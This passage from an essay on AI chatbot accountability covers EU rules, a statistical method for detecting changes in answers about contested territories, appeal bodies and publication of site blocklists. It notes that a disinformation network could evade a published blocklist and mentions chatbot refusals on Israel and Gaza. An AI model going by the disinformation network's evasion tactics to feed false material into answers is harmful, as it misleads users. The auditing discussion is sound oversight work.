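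The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations as a form of harmful manipulation. A secret instruction to deny a massacre to millions of users might qualify. Replacing "occupied" with "disputed" probably wouldn't, and neither would blocking questions about Gaza because the company was nervous. This part of the code applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The public receives at most a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks. Neither the code nor the AI Act requires a company to tell users that it has changed an answer about a war.

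The Digital Services Act may let outsiders check more. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). From January 2027 OpenAI must assess risks as the Act requires, undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). A researcher could ask which sites ChatGPT cited about a war before and after a certain date, or whether OpenAI had barred any.

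It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The designation rests on its search function, and most people also use it without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess as well. Covering only search would do less harm for recent events, since those answers usually depend on it. But it could prevent outsiders from checking how fine-tuning affects answers a model can give from memory, such as a description of Crimea's legal status. OpenAI can also contest a request for data that would expose trade secrets, so the first researchers to ask may wait a long time.

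### Testing by repeated questions

Outsiders can also test the model itself. Testing can detect any change that affects the answers, however the company made it, but it has to start before the change. Comparing one answer from before with one from after proves little, because answers vary even when nothing has changed.

Suppose a model calls the Golan "occupied" in 60% of its answers, and an adjustment reduces this to 40%. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power). The number of answers they need from each version of the model is

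n = [a√(2p(1 − p)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.4 and p is their average, 0.5. The constants for 5% significance and 80% power are a = 1.96 and b = 0.84. The numerator is about 3.88 and the denominator is 0.04, which gives 97 answers per version. Smaller changes take far more answers to detect. A fall from 60% to 50% is half as large and takes 388 answers per version, four times as many.

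A tester who doesn't know what the company might change has to ask about many subjects. With fifty questions and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the answers to two or three will on average seem to have changed even if none has, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by fifty, which lowers the risk allowed on each question to 0.1%. The constant a then rises to 3.29 and the sample to 212 answers per question and version. Testing fifty questions on two versions therefore takes 21,200 answers in one language. A university could afford this, but a journalist with a free account couldn't do it by hand.

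Crude changes can be detected with much less data. If a model answers a question five times out of five and then refuses it five times out of five, chance would produce a split that extreme less than 1% of the time. This is why users could notice Bard's block without any statistics. Dai and colleagues also recorded a rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel, but that rise probably came from about four pages. If four pages switch and each is equally likely to go either way, all four will switch in the same direction one time in eight.

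These calculations assume independent answers, and repeats of a single prompt don't provide them. Asking "Is the Golan occupied?" 97 times in new chats shows how the model responds to that sentence. It shows much less about how the model answers people who put the question differently, because every repeat shares the quirks of the same wording. A common correction is

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

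where n is the total number of answers, m is the number of repeats per wording, and r measures how alike the answers to one wording are, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.3, ten wordings asked ten times each give 100 answers but only about 27 independent ones. The 97 repeats of one sentence are worth about three. It is better to ask 97 different wordings once each, and to use the same list before and after so that each wording serves as its own comparison. Stored answers make repetition even less informative. America.gov reuses some of its answers, so a hundred quick repeats there might return one answer a hundred times.

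Unannounced updates can also distort a before-and-after comparison. If a company replaces its model halfway through the first round of questions, the "before" sample mixes two models and any difference looks smaller than it was. If it replaces the model between rounds, answers on every topic may shift, and the tester may mistake a general change of style for a decision about the Golan. Control questions help because if answers about Cyprus, vaccines and football change as much as answers about the Golan, a new model is the more likely explanation. Developers can often pay for access to a dated version whose weights stay fixed, but that version may lack the prompt, filters and search that ordinary users get.

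There may be no single answer to test, because ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier chats and saved preferences, and companies often try out a change on some users first. New accounts in several countries, with memory turned off, allow a cleaner comparison, but they don't show what a regular user in Haifa or Damascus sees. When a chatbot searches the web, its answers can also change because the web has changed. A tester should save the pages it cites, since a new UN report could explain a new answer better than any decision by the company.

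Testing can show that the answers changed, and perhaps when, but not who asked for the change or why. So it works best alongside a log of changes. An auditor can check whether an entry from that week explains the shift, and investigate large shifts that the log doesn't explain.

### Who could hear an appeal

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt by a technology company to let outsiders overrule it. Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts but need only respond publicly to its policy recommendations. In December 2023 the board took no more than two weeks from announcing its review to rule on two videos from the Israel-Hamas war, one showing the aftermath of a strike near Gaza's al-Shifa hospital.

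In 2021 the Board recommended an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias, which led to something close to an audit of its moderation during an ongoing conflict. The consultancy BSR, which did the review, found that Meta had removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew during that May's fighting, partly because it had a program for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The Board also asked about Israeli government requests connected with the fighting, and Meta, then called Facebook, declined to answer fully. A board overseeing AI answers would need the right to see such requests.

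The split between binding decisions and advice would also have to change. The author of a post can appeal to get it back, but restoring one chatbot answer about Crimea, given in a private conversation, would help nobody. A panel on AI answers should therefore be able to reverse the stance policy itself, and people who live in the territory should be able to appeal even if they have never used the product.

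A press ombudsman is cheaper and faster, but has less power. Since 1997 the Guardian has had a readers' editor, who handles complaints and corrections and can be dismissed only by the trust that owns the newspaper. In one dispute over the paper's wording, anyone could read the old rule, the new one and the reason for the change. The paper stated in a 2012 correction that Tel Aviv was Israel's capital. After a pro-Israel monitoring group complained to the press regulator, the paper withdrew the statement in print and amended its public style guide, but did not accept that the world recognizes Jerusalem as the capital.

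A publisher can abolish its ombudsman whenever it wants. The New York Times eliminated its public editor in 2017, arguing that readers on social media now served as a watchdog. That argument was debatable for a newspaper and would be weaker for a chatbot, because users can't see the answers other users get.

Wikipedia offers the fullest record. Its page histories show what each edit changed, when, and which account made it, and editors argue about wording on public discussion pages. In November 2025, its co-founder Jimmy Wales objected on one of these pages that the article on genocide in Gaza was not neutral, and other editors answered him there. Musk also complained about Grok in public, but the decisions that followed were not public. An AI company could easily keep a readable history of its stance policies, though it can't produce one for its model's weights.

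Openness has not prevented conflict among Wikipedia's editors. Only accounts at least 30 days old with 500 edits may normally edit articles on the Arab-Israeli conflict, and in January 2025 the site's arbitration committee barred eight editors from the subject. Identifying editors can also put them in danger. In March 2022 police in Belarus arrested Mark Bernstein, a prolific editor of the Russian-language Wikipedia, after a Telegram channel identified him and accused him over his edits about the invasion of Ukraine. A company should publish the role of whoever approves a stance policy, but it may need to give some names only to an auditor.

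### Manipulation, lobbying and delay

Publishing the rules can help people who want to get around them. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports warnings that criminals could exploit Anthropic's published prompts, though it suggests that the decision did not greatly increase the threat. The risk depends on what the company publishes. Few people would gain much from learning that a model writes "occupied" about the Golan, but a list of barred sites would let the people behind the Pravda network move their articles to new addresses the same day. They could also discover the block by asking the chatbot about their own articles, so keeping the list secret would do little more than delay them.

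A company could publish its rule for barring sites immediately and the list itself three months later. To show that it hadn't rewritten the list in the meantime, it could post the list's digital fingerprint with the rule. An auditor could check the full list in confidence during the delay. The EU's code already describes suitable outsiders, who must protect commercial secrets and not depend financially on the company. That last condition is hard to meet if the company pays them, so a regulator or a fund with several contributors should choose and pay the auditor.

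Confidential audits carry their own risk, since the public has to trust an auditor it can't check. A government could pressure the auditor as easily as it could pressure the company. The auditor should therefore publish how many entries it examined, how many failed and which governments had made requests, even if the details stay secret.

Lobbying is a more awkward problem. A public rule with an appeal route gives every embassy and advocacy group somewhere to write, and a company that fears their letters may write no rule at all. Chan sees a similar danger in publishing how well models follow their rules, because developers might respond by making the rules vague. But governments already lobby, usually in private. If the panel published every submission and considered only new evidence or arguments, ten thousand copies of one letter would count once. This wouldn't stop a well-funded state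 from commissioning new arguments every month, and a people without a state would still find it harder to compete.

Urgent corrections shouldn't wait for any of this. If a chatbot is repeating a forged evacuation order, the company should stop that first and write the entry afterwards, perhaps within 24 hours. The emergency change could expire after two weeks unless someone outside the team that made it approves an extension. This rule would have forced Google to reconsider Bard's block within weeks.

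Automatic expiry suits refusals better than corrections of fact. If reviewers missed a deadline, a filter would lapse and users would get answers again, which is usually the safer mistake. But if a correction lapsed, the forged order would reappear in answers. The company should keep a factual correction in place after the deadline and publicly mark it as unreviewed until someone decides. Where possible, it should make emergency changes through the system prompt or a filter, because changes made by fine-tuning can't be set to expire.
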